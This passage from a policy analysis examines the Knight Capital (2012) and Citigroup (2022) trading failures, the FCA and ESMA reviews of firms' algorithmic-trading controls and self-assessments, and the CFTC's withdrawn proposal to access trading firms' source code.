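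When trading began, seven servers handled the new programme's orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's systems detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router. From 212 parent orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

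Knight had a limit that should have caught this. The unexplained trades went into an account whose positions were not supposed to exceed $2 million. Knight's unwanted holdings grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so the account would have passed its limit almost immediately. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Staff watched the firm's positions on a screen that registered trades only after they had happened, fell behind in heavy trading, and sent no automatic alerts. The screen did not display the limits either, so the person watching had to know them already. Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

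An automatic stop would have worked even if nobody at Knight had heard of Power Peg, and Knight could have set a high threshold. A stop at $200 million, a hundred times the account's limit, would have halted the router after about 80 seconds if positions had grown at their average pace. Knight would then have held 3% of the positions it ended up with. The firm already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group.

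Knight's staff tried to diagnose the fault while the router went on trading. The head of the New York Stock Exchange said that the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell, according to Infowarrior's copy of the press report *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch*. In one attempted repair, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. That made matters worse, because incoming orders then triggered the old Power Peg code on those servers too. Going back to the last working version is a normal response when something breaks just after an update, but it failed here because the fault was on the one server that the update had not reached.

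A description of the design might have helped at this point. A note saying that the flag had previously activated Power Peg would have warned staff against restoring the old version, if they had found the note while the router was making 1,500 trades a second. The SEC recommended something less demanding, clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Staff can follow such guidance before they know what is wrong.

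### Knight's description, reviews and certificate

The Market Access Rule required Knight to have a written description of its controls from July 2011. The compliance department first produced an incomplete list. In September it wrote a narrative that left out an entire trading group responsible for much of the firm's order flow. The January 2012 draft still omitted the lead market making desk, which had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when it kept using data from a weekend disaster test after real trading had resumed. Knight did not add the desk until July 2012, shortly before the accident.

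The gaps did some harm because reviewers had to spend considerable time repairing the document before they could use it to judge the controls. A more serious fault was that staff inventoried the controls Knight already had and confirmed that these worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. Some staff disagreed about whether the written procedures called for evaluating a control or just recording that it existed. Even a complete inventory would not have listed the missing automatic stop, so a reader would have had to notice that it wasn't there.

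Knight had also responded narrowly to earlier accidents. After the October loss, it changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons. When the SEC (2013) announced the Knight case, its first under the Market Access Rule, the enforcement official Daniel Hawke said brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

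The chief executive's certificate of March 2012 was also defective. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed the certificate met the requirement. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. Correct wording would almost certainly have made no difference on 1 August, because the same people would have signed it just as confidently. A certificate can prevent an accident only if having to sign it makes someone investigate, and the reviews behind this one had never considered a router failure.

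Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Its trading loss was far larger, at about $440 million before tax, according to a statement the firm made the day after the accident, quoted in Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos*. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, the July after the accident.

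John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, argued in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that the SEC's order should not be read as an explanation of the accident, because it lists what Knight failed to do but not why its engineers thought the system was safe. The order does not explain why they moved the counter in 2005, or how many other automatic emails the recipients of the 97 warnings had to deal with. Allspaw also thought that regulators decide what phrases such as "reasonably designed" mean only after an accident, since the same controls would have seemed adequate the day before.

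Allspaw's criticism is persuasive when applied to the SEC's claims about procedures. Many firms have presumably skipped a second check without losing $460 million, and the SEC does not compare Knight with them in its order. The SEC was fairly careful, though, in writing that a second check "could have" identified the missed server. The criticism is weaker when applied to the missing stop. A firm can cap its holdings without foreseeing a particular fault, and Knight had decided well before the accident that this account should hold at most $2 million.

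### Citigroup's mistaken basket

The second failure, at Citigroup, began with a typing error. The bank's Delta One desk in London sells clients products that follow the price of shares, and trades those shares to offset its risk. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs almost minute by minute what happened on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain.

A Citigroup trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. A tool for working out the contents of such baskets was unavailable, so the trader used the desk's order system directly. It had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth $7,684.40, so the basket came to about $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

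The trader then checked a field that normally shows the value of the basket, which the system calculates by multiplying the number of units by the index price. The price feed was down, and the system used −1 in place of the price. The field therefore displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a window appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. It listed hard and soft blocks together. One soft block, a $100 million limit on the whole basket, should have displayed the basket's total value. Its message was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, showed only that the total could not be found. The system let the trader override all the soft warnings with one click, without scrolling through them. A second window then gave the total value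 of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK".

The FCA's figures show how much each barrier stopped.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Order system sends the rest on | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system refuses some of these | 7 | $7 billion |
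| Algorithm accepts the remainder | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders stay active until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The two British regulators give different figures for the size of the error. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) puts the mistaken orders in Citigroup's trading system at $196 billion, while the Financial Conduct Authority says $189 billion went to the algorithm for execution. The difference comes from seven orders that the trading system rejected because data was missing or a market was closed for the holiday.

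By the time the trader cancelled, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. It was a common type that aims for the day's average price by splitting each order into child orders, according to how much of the share usually trades at each time of day. It was therefore spreading the sale over the rest of the day. The fund company's program on 6 May 2010 had sped up as trading volume rose, but this one followed a schedule based on historical volumes, and its slow pace limited the damage. The FCA found that the algorithm performed as Citigroup expected. A full description of it would have been accurate but would not have prevented the error.

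The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and its limit on the day of the error was $4 billion. Citigroup had never extended it to London, where the hard blocks applied only to individual stocks and allowed up to $2 billion in each. The firm also had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but it covered only orders that bypassed the algorithms. According to the FCA, either block would have cancelled the entire basket if it had applied.

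Citigroup did have an explanation duty, since the PRA required an inventory of its London controls. Comparing that inventory with a list of New York's controls would have shown the difference between them. But Citigroup's records were unreliable. In 2022 an outside review found that the firm had documented one threshold wrongly, that some controls had different names in the inventory and in the trading systems, and that the inventory left out the order system's volume and price controls. A better inventory might well have helped, but only if someone had compared the two offices.

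The duty to test could have helped more. Citigroup tested each system separately and never followed an order through all of them. A tester could have entered an absurdly large basket, overridden the soft warnings and watched how far the orders got. That would have revealed the missing limit even if nobody had noticed its absence from a document. To find the misleading value of −58,000,000, the tester would also have had to cut off the price feed.

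### Alerts that nobody acted on

The trading system produced 284 alerts within six seconds of receiving the orders, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally watched for these alerts was on leave, and one of its posts had been vacant for a year. Colleagues who usually looked after clients' orders were covering for it. As prices fell, they answered clients who were asking why, and looked for the cause themselves by phoning other trading desks and searching the news. Their own monitoring system already linked all the alerts to one desk and one trader.

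A separate risk team watched for disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15% from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. A 5% threshold would have stopped more of the selling.

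The trader eventually found the mistake. At 9:07 the trader opened a risk screen, expecting to see a position of about $1 billion that would gain if shares rose. The screen showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, and it was growing quickly. After several attempts the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10:30, about 15 minutes after placing them.

By then, an index of continental European shares had fallen just over 4% in five minutes. Sweden's main index fell as much as 8%, and the drop briefly erased about €300 billion in market value across Europe, according to Bloomberg's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*. Mellor (2022) reported in *One Citi trader's bungled inputting error sparked a flash crash* that Belgium's index lost over 5% and the French and Dutch indices about 3%. Citigroup acknowledged the trader's error, which cost it $48 million.

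Sales of $1.4 billion seem small beside a fall of that size. John Plassard of the Swiss bank Mirabaud told Bloomberg that the real problem was the other algorithms and the stop orders that the mistake had triggered. This is plausible, since stop orders had also deepened the fall in individual shares in 2010. But the British notices do not reconstruct what other firms' programs did, and the FCA writes only that the sales "coincided" with the drop. Given the timing, Citigroup's orders almost certainly started the fall, but it is unclear how much of it they caused directly.

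### What Citigroup and its regulator had already written down

The PRA first warned Citigroup about its controls in April 2018, over the way the firm recorded trades. In November 2019 it reported substantial weaknesses across the business. A year later it pointed to a lack of preventive controls, including checks on orders before they left the firm. In November 2021 it expressed "significant regulatory concern" and ordered an outside review of the technology behind Citigroup's high-frequency trading. The firm's own auditors and compliance staff were reporting similar problems, and several of the weaknesses they recorded reappeared on 2 May 2022.

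| Weakness on record | Who recorded it | What happened on 2 May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody monitored traders' overrides of soft blocks | Internal audit, August 2020 | The trader overrode all the soft warnings at once |
| The firm had too few preventive controls, such as pre-trade checks | PRA, November 2020 | No hard block covered the basket's total value |
| Independent real-time monitoring needed extending | Internal audit, September 2021 | The risk team's software hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts |
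| Staff could not show that they had tested controls adequately | Internal audit, September 2021 | Citigroup had never tested the whole path of an order |

The August 2020 audit warned that mistaken orders could exceed the risk the firm was willing to take and disrupt the market. That November, a Delta One trader closed a warning window about price limits. A software update had applied the wrong limit, and the basket then traded far too slowly. The trader explained that these warnings appeared often. The loss was minor, but eighteen months before the crash, Citigroup had seen traders click through warnings on the same desk and in the same order system.

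An incident at Citigroup in May 2021 resembled Knight's even more closely. In January Citigroup had asked its technology staff to switch off some checks that another system already performed. A software bug also disabled a check for duplicate child orders, and nobody noticed for four months. Then a single client order set off about 600 child orders a second. An exchange noticed the problem, but the router had generated more than a million child orders by the time Citigroup's staff stopped it. Citigroup's monitoring had not detected the problem because the disabled check could not raise an alert. In November 2020 an internal audit had judged the mandatory automatic checks in the electronic trading business to be well designed and effective, but at least one of them was disabled two months later.

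In August 2020 the PRA had written to firms about weak trading controls, stressed the value of hard and soft blocks on large trades, and asked each firm to assess itself. Citigroup replied candidly in March 2021, reporting weaknesses on all 11 of the PRA's issues and 59 actions to correct them. The PRA sent detailed comments in January 2022, objecting that Citigroup had not addressed some of the original letter's points about preventive controls, such as using past accidents and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first.

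The PRA acknowledges that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified and kept the regulator informed. The warnings were less specific than they look in hindsight, and none of those listed in the PRA's notice mentions the missing limit on a basket's total value. The audits may even have made such a gap harder to see, because they often summarised their results as the percentage of tested controls that worked, which was 61% on the Delta One desk in November 2020. A missing control cannot be tested, so its absence does not lower this percentage. The percentage also gives equal weight to a minor check and to one that could stop a $444 billion order.

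In May 2024 the PRA fined Citigroup £33.88 million and the FCA fined it £27.77 million, both after a 30% discount for settling early. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. In the same month the German regulator BaFin fined Citigroup's German arm €12.975 million. That company had outsourced the monitoring and management of its algorithmic trading to London, according to BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024), but it was still responsible for having effective controls of its own.

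### Faults outside the algorithm

The logic of both algorithms was clear. Knight's router was supposed to stop when it had filled an order, and Citigroup's algorithm was supposed to spread a sale over the day. A description of either would have given a regulator no cause for alarm. Knight's trouble came from an incomplete installation and Citigroup's from a number entered in the wrong box. Information also got lost between systems at both firms. Confirmation that customers had their shares never reached Knight's router, and most of the alerts never reached Citigroup's risk team.

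Both firms also had the right kind of safeguard in another part of the business. Knight could automatically shut down certain strategies, but not its router. Citigroup could block an oversized basket in New York, but not in London. Reviewers who checked existing controls one at a time were unlikely to notice these gaps. They would have had to ask why one desk had a protection that another lacked, or pick a bad outcome, such as a runaway order, and check whether any control would stop it.

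Knight's description of its controls was incomplete and its reviewers overlooked the danger, so one could argue that the requirements to explain failed because Knight did not meet them properly. That is harder to argue for Citigroup. Its inventory was faulty, but its auditors were often frank, its self-assessment admitted weaknesses on every issue, and the PRA had much of this in writing. These documents led to plans and progress reports, but traders could still override hundreds of warnings with a click.

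Two disasters are poor evidence about explanation duties in general. Regulators publish orders about firms that failed, but seldom about firms where a reviewer found old code and deleted it, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often documents prevent failures, if they do. Allspaw made a related point about Knight, citing research from other industries that found people depart from written procedures about as often before safe outcomes as before accidents.

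Citigroup's response to the crash showed how quickly a firm can fix its controls once it treats the work as urgent. Three days after the crash, Citigroup cut the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The next day it returned the price control to 5%. On 13 May, eleven days after the crash, it gave the London desk a $4 billion hard block on the total value of a basket, the same limit New York had. The crash also prompted ESMA to review pre-trade controls at other firms, and ESMA later set standards for hard and soft blocks.

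## What did supervisors find when they read the firms' documents?

Supervisors have also read documents from whole groups of trading firms, whether or not anything had gone wrong. These reviews show better than accident reports what firms normally produce when they have to explain their algorithms. Nearly all the firms had basic order limits, but the quality of their paperwork varied widely, and some of the staff responsible for questioning algorithms did not know enough to do so.

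### Ten trading firms in Britain

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms of different sizes. Such firms trade with their own money, usually by algorithm and often at high speed. FCA staff read each firm's latest self-assessment under RTS 6, its validation report and the supporting documents. They checked whether the firm had addressed every part of RTS 6, how good the self-assessment was and what evidence supported its conclusions. They then requested data and looked at particular areas more closely, partly in meetings with the firms. The FCA reported most results as applying to "most", "many" or "some" firms, so readers can't tell exactly how many firms had a given fault.

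Self-assessments had improved since an earlier FCA review in 2018, and most firms understood their duties better. But some had left out whole subjects that RTS 6 covers, such as outsourced technology and the training of compliance staff. Some had outdated policies, or did not refer to the policies on which their self-assessments were based. Missing subjects are easy to overlook because the rest of the document can be accurate, so the reader has to check it against the regulation.

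Most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms. Many of these described each algorithm's intended behaviour and named its owner, the people approved to operate it and the markets where it traded. Anyone monitoring an algorithm's orders can compare them with the description of its intended behaviour. Some inventories did not name the approved operators, which would make unauthorised use harder to detect.

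Most firms also had a clear definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, however small, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as minor. Other firms had never written the definition down, or gave their boards no information about new launches.

The reviewers found larger differences among compliance staff, who must have at least a general understanding of the firm's algorithms. At some firms they had strong technical knowledge and questioned developers before launch about how an algorithm would behave in the market. At others they knew too little to challenge the trading, and some also had a weak grasp of the order limits. A developer's explanation to such a colleague may formally satisfy the rule, but the colleague would probably not notice a mistake in it.

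Some firms had a poor understanding of how the algorithms they used from other companies had been developed, although RTS 6 makes users fully responsible for software they buy. This is not always the user's fault, as industry respondents told ESMA (2021) that intellectual property protections kept firms from the code and data they needed to test such products properly. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA told firms to secure contracts that give them access to test documents and records and let them suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A small firm may struggle to get those terms from a large supplier.

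The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a freedom-of-information request, confirms that it also used attestations with two firms. An attestation is a formal statement in which a firm vouches to the regulator that it has done, or will do, what the rules require. The FCA attached its original request to the reply and said it had made no further data requests since completing the review. It replied only about a month after publishing its findings, so the reply shows little about the long-term follow-up.

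### How much had changed since 2018?

The earlier review, the FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018), combined several pieces of work done before MiFID II took effect. FCA staff followed algorithms from development to launch and interviewed traders, researchers, programmers, control staff and senior managers.

| | 2018 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Principal traders, investment banks and investment managers; no number given | Ten principal trading firms |
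| Inventories | Some firms had only generic descriptions | Complete at most firms |
| Material changes | Firms had difficulty showing what counted as one | Clear definition at most firms |
| Compliance staff | Quality of challenge varied considerably | Knowledge and challenge still varied |
| Records of decisions | Poor "on many occasions" | Clear launch procedures at most firms, with gaps at some |
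| Pre-trade controls | All firms had the main types | Adequate at all ten |

This comparison probably overstates the firms' improvement a little. In 2018 the FCA found that some senior managers knew too little about their firm's algorithms, particularly at firms that did not specialise in algorithmic trading, and the 2025 sample included no non-specialist firms. The duty to write a self-assessment under RTS 6 began only in January 2018, and the FCA's report that February explained the duty but did not rate any self-assessments. The FCA's judgement that self-assessments have improved is believable, since firms have had seven years of practice, but outsiders have no earlier ratings to check it against.

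Pre-trade controls changed least, because in 2018 every firm already had limits in the main areas that RTS 6 covers, such as the price, size and number of orders. A principal trading firm has good reason to install such limits even without a rule, because a runaway algorithm would lose the firm's own money. In 2025 the FCA found adequate controls at all ten firms, even though some had not documented who was responsible for them.

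Having a limit is a low standard, though. In 2018 the FCA saw simple limits, such as a single cap on messages for the whole trading day, and better ones that applied to 15-minute periods or single shares. Some firms had set broad limits so far above their normal trading that they would rarely stop anything. The FCA also does not describe testing the controls itself in 2025, for example by having a firm enter an absurd order in a test system. It relied on documents, data and meetings. A favourable assessment can also soon go out of date, as one at Citigroup did.

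### Few European regulators asked for the documents

Only a minority of national regulators in the EU asked firms for their self-assessments, according to ESMA's *MiFID II consultation paper on algorithmic trading*, published in December 2020. Few used their power to demand descriptions of strategies, limits and tests, and those that did mostly waited for a periodic inspection. ESMA added that algorithmic trading firms are concentrated in a few countries, so the regulators that requested self-assessments may well have supervised a large share of the firms.

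The regulators who read the firms' self-assessments found them useful but hard to compare, because RTS 6 sets no format and some firms wrote far more than others. ESMA proposed a standard form and wanted firms to send the self-assessment to their regulator without being asked. In exchange for more thorough work, it offered to make the self-assessment due every two years instead of every year.

The industry mostly disliked the standard form. AFME, which lobbies for banks in Europe's wholesale markets, warned of a "tick the box" culture in its *Reply form for the Consultation Paper on the Algorithim Trading* (2021). FIA EPTA (2021), which represents 30 principal trading firms, replied that its members had already built procedures around the existing rule, so changing it should require a strong reason. But it supported minimum standards for exchanges' self-assessments and compulsory submission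 of them. ICMA, the bond market's trade body, opposed an overly prescriptive format in its *Reply form for the Consultation Paper* but accepted that firms should do the work diligently and hand it over promptly on request.

AFME's worry about box-ticking has some merit, because a standard form could encourage reviewers to check only what is listed, as Knight's reviewers did. AFME also argued that there was no real problem with the self-assessments because so few regulators requested them. That argument is less convincing, since regulators can't find fault with documents they haven't read.

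ESMA dropped the standard form in its 2021 report to the European Commission, after a slight majority of respondents opposed it. It still recommended compulsory submission of self-assessments every two years, and insisted that each should be a proper examination and more than "just a statement of compliance". According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *ESMA publishes MiFID II review report on algorithmic trading* (2021), ESMA concluded overall that the rules on algorithmic trading had no fundamental problems and had delivered on their objectives. Its evidence on the duties of trading firms came largely from questionnaires to regulators and comments from the industry. That evidence shows that the people applying the rules were fairly content with them, but not how many accidents the rules prevented.

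### The European review of order controls

After the crash of May 2022, European regulators first sent a sample of firms questionnaires about their pre-trade controls. In January 2024, ESMA (2024) announced a fuller joint review with the national regulators for that year. It covered how firms set their limits, used hard and soft blocks, monitored the controls and kept them working when they outsourced trading to other countries. The law firm CMS dates this joint review to 2022, the year of the crash, in its summary *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

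The results came in July 2025. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reported that most firms had built pre-trade controls into their trading and risk management, but that implementation and governance often varied and were "not always robust". ESMA repeated this conclusion in its 2026 briefing without giving the number of firms examined or the share with weak controls. The finding resembles the FCA's but is too vague to show whether EU firms were better or worse than British ones.

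In the briefing, ESMA expects firms to record why they chose each limit, using quantitative data, and to explain in the yearly self-assessment why they have left out any type of control that RTS 6 requires. Such an explanation could expose a gap like Citigroup's in London, if the firm checks each trading desk separately.

ESMA's instruction to go through RTS 6 article by article provides some of the structure that the abandoned form would have supplied. A firm that followed it would be unlikely to leave out outsourcing or compliance training, as some of the ten firms the FCA reviewed did, but it could still mark every article "compliant" without explaining why. ESMA therefore asks for a clear rationale and expects national regulators to check who in the firm wrote, reviewed and approved the assessment. When ESMA (2026) issued the guidance, it acknowledged that the regulators' own practices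 had diverged on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing.

In the United States, FINRA (2025) covers the Market Access Rule in its annual oversight report. The report selects noteworthy findings from FINRA's recent supervision of brokers, so readers can't use it to estimate how common a fault is. According to *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks*, a summary by the consultancy ACA Group, brokers should fit their pre-trade financial controls to their business and document any adjustments made during the day. A record of temporary changes might have prompted somebody at Citigroup to tighten the price control the firm had loosened in March 2020.

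### Discipline or paperwork?

On one view, writing an explanation disciplines a firm even if no regulator reads it, because staff have to find out what they are running before they can describe it. The most direct evidence comes from exchanges, which must assess themselves under a similar regulation. A handful told ESMA that doing so had helped them improve their processes or find deficiencies, including system faults and low-level risks that they then fixed. One developed a new trading system to meet the requirements.

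This evidence is encouraging but limited. ESMA noted that such results were not common, the exchanges were reporting on themselves, and some of the improvements were to the paperwork. Regulators who read the exchanges' assessments thought they looked more like statements of compliance than real examinations. Trading firms may differ from exchanges, which run one central system and change it less often than a trading firm changes its algorithms.

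In the FCA's 2025 review, larger firms generally wrote the most comprehensive self-assessments, but all ten firms, large and small, had adequate pre-trade controls. This gives some support to the view that the quality of the documents firms must produce depends more on their size and effort than on their safety. But RTS 6 lets smaller and simpler firms do less, so their shorter documents are partly what the law intends. The FCA also found significant differences in compliance even after allowing for the scale and complexity of each firm's trading.

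A firm's size is also a poor guide to whether anyone questioned its explanation of an algorithm. In 2018 the FCA found that compliance staff at most of the smaller specialist firms were involved throughout the development and launch of an algorithm, though they did not always know what to ask. At larger and more complex firms, compliance staff were not always fully involved. A large firm could therefore have extensive documentation for an algorithm that its compliance staff had hardly discussed with the developers.

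Writing these documents seems most useful when someone has to use them or argue with their author. Some of the FCA's ten firms had outside auditors review their self-assessments, which often led to recommendations and a list of actions that the firm then tracked. Inventories can also be useful without a regulator, because managers need to know which algorithms they have and who may run them. A self-assessment that only its authors examine is much harder to justify. Even an honest one may change little, as Citigroup's long list of admitted weaknesses showed.

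None of these reviews compares the quality of firms' documents with the firms' records of mistaken orders or other incidents. The FCA's sample would have been too small for a comparison based on serious failures. If one firm in a hundred had a serious failure each year, a regulator following ten firms for two years would have an 82% chance of seeing none, whatever the quality of the firms' documents.

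A better study would grade the self-assessments of many firms and count less serious events at each, such as mistaken orders that a hard block stopped. Firms may soon have some of the data, since ESMA now expects them to record how often each pre-trade control is triggered. Researchers would have to account for how tight each firm's limits are, because a careful firm with tight limits may block more orders than a careless one whose limits are too high to stop anything.

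## Would reading the source code have told regulators more?

British and European supervisors mostly judged algorithms by what firms wrote about them. In late 2015 the CFTC, the American futures regulator, proposed to let its staff read the source code. The code contains every step the program performs, including any that a written description leaves out. The CFTC dropped the plan in 2020 after a long dispute, which was much more about whether the government should be able to demand such valuable secrets so easily than about what anyone would learn from reading them.

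### Five years of Regulation Automated Trading

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), usually called Reg AT, dealt with futures exchanges, where automated systems took part in more than 60% of trading volume. It would have required firms to test every change to their code, document the strategy and design of their own software, and keep a repository of all the code they used in live trading, with a log of who made each material change, when, and why. The proposal would also have required many unregistered principal trading firms to register with the CFTC.

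Firms would have had to keep the code for five years and show it to CFTC or Justice Department staff on request, without a subpoena, according to Katten's *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders*. The National Law Review explained that registration would also have let the authorities inspect nearly any record of a firm's futures business, including its trading strategy, without a subpoena.

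The commissioners issued the proposal unanimously, but one of them, J. Christopher Giancarlo, already had doubts. DTN's *CFTC Proposes Automated Trading Rule* (2015) reported that he knew of no other industry in which the federal government had "such easy access" to a firm's intellectual property. The CFTC received 54 comment letters, then held a public roundtable in June 2016 and received 19 more, all of which expressed concern.

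That November the CFTC voted two to one to revise the plan, with Giancarlo against. Under the new version, staff could obtain code only with the commissioners' approval, through either a subpoena or a "special call", a demand for information by the staff who monitor the markets (Cadwalader 2016).

| | Subpoena (existing law) | 2015 proposal | Special call (2016 revision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the commissioners vote first? | Yes | No | Yes |
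| Does the procedure let the firm challenge the demand before a judge? | Yes | No | No |

The revision also affected fewer firms. The CFTC now expected to cover about 120, including 50 that would be registering for the first time, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Approves Supplemental Proposal*. The agency received another 27 letters, with objections including that the rules were too detailed and that their benefits did not justify the cost.

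In June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw both versions. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejected registration of these firms, access to code without a subpoena, and detailed lists of compulsory risk controls. The CFTC turned instead to three short principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, subject all electronic orders to pre-trade controls, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles don't require trading firms to keep or disclose code, though the CFTC can still subpoena it.

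In October 2026, CFTC chairman Michael Selig promised a "grounded" approach to finance conducted by AI agents and asked the industry for its views, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he also asked who is accountable for software that trades crypto on a user's behalf. A firm could accept responsibility for such software without showing anyone its code.

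### Arguments against easier access

Giancarlo (2016) argued in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that, because the CFTC could already subpoena code, the proposal changed only whether the owner had a say. A firm that receives a subpoena can contest its scope and timing and argue that some material is legally privileged, but a special call would remove that opportunity. Nothing in the proposal stopped the monitoring staff from passing the code to the CFTC's enforcement lawyers, who would otherwise have needed a subpoena.

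The argument against the 2016 version is strong because a special call needed the same vote as a subpoena. A special call would have saved time only when a firm would have fought the subpoena. The 2015 version, which required no vote, would have been faster. By adding the vote, the CFTC gave up most of that speed and still left firms without a hearing.

Giancarlo also thought the plan might violate the constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and the loss of property without due process. Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted to withdraw the plan in 2020, called the plan "likely unconstitutional". The rule never took effect, so no court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

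The fear of theft was understandable, since code is usually a trading firm's most valuable secret, according to Crowell Trade Secrets Trends' *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). Giancarlo listed recent security failures in government, including the loss of 21.5 million personnel records and a former bank regulator's missing thumb drives, which held thousands of files. The CFTC had replied by citing existing confidentiality laws. But Giancarlo also suggested safeguards, such as reading the code at the firm's premises or on computers with no internet connection, and returning it afterwards. These would make the risk of theft a much weaker reason not to read the code.

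He also predicted that other agencies and foreign governments would copy the rule and demand the code of phones, search engines and driverless cars. Bill Harts of the Modern Markets Initiative, a lobby group for trading firms, made a similar prediction in *A "Source" of Serious Concern*. Another American agency would still need its own legal authority, so the CFTC's rule would not have decided whether Apple or Google had to hand over code. The prediction about foreign governments is harder to dismiss, since the United States had been opposing Chinese demands to see American companies' code.

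Software bought from suppliers raised a more practical problem. The 2016 version made trading firms responsible for handing over their suppliers' code, although suppliers had already said they would refuse. European firms have had similar trouble with their suppliers.

The objection about cost and rigidity applied mainly to the compulsory controls. Heath Tarbert, the CFTC's chairman in 2020, argued that Reg AT would have locked in a list of controls written in 2015, although futures volumes had since grown by more than 50%. He preferred principles because he thought exchanges understood their own risks better than the regulator did and could adjust their controls as trading changed. Quintenz added that exchanges and firms already had good reason to protect themselves. An archive of old code does not go out of date in this way, so Tarbert's argument has little bearing on whether firms should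 keep one.

### Arguments for access, and the dissents of 2020

Supporters of the 2016 revision expected it to give investigators quick access to code when they suspected manipulation (Markets Media, 2016). The stronger reason for the plan was to preserve evidence, because a subpoena is of little use if the firm has overwritten the program. With a repository, an investigator could retrieve the version that ran on a particular day and see who had changed it and why.

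The CFTC could have kept the repository and dropped the special call, since preserving code does not require giving regulators access without a subpoena. The agency believed firms already followed most of its development and testing requirements, which suggests the extra cost would have been modest for many. But the commenters opposed both the duty to preserve code and the access to it.

A log might also deter misconduct, because programmers would know that investigators could trace a manipulative function back to them. But a programmer who wrote such a function would be unlikely to record its real purpose, and the rule never took effect, so there is no evidence that it would have deterred anyone.

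Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, the two commissioners who voted against withdrawing Reg AT, mainly wanted to keep its controls on firms and exchanges. Neither defended access to code without a subpoena. Behnam acknowledged that market participants had valid concerns, but thought that disliking a few ideas was no reason to discard the rest. Berkovitz wrote that parts of Reg AT "may have been a bridge too far".

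Behnam argued that the new principles required nothing new. The CFTC wrote in its document that exchanges were already dealing with most, if not all, of the risks, and it did not define a "market disruption" or a "system anomaly" there. He warned that these vague terms left exchanges without certainty and gave the CFTC a "blank check" to punish them after the next failure. He also thought that voting down a proposal an earlier commission had issued unanimously set a dangerous precedent.

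Behnam's example was Eurodollar futures, which are bets on dollar interest rates. In September and October 2019, the data generated by activity in these futures reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought a compulsory limit on messages could have prevented the episode. The majority could have cited the same events as proof that exchanges adapt their rules without being told to, though this exchange did so only after the problem appeared.

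Berkovitz voted to publish the principles for comment but doubted they would have much practical effect. An existing rule required exchanges, in general terms, to maintain risk controls. He reasoned that if the CFTC thought exchanges needed further clarity, the general rule had not been enough. He also wanted controls at several stages of an order's life, including at the firm where it starts. Knight's lack of an automatic stop supports this view.

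### What the code leaves out

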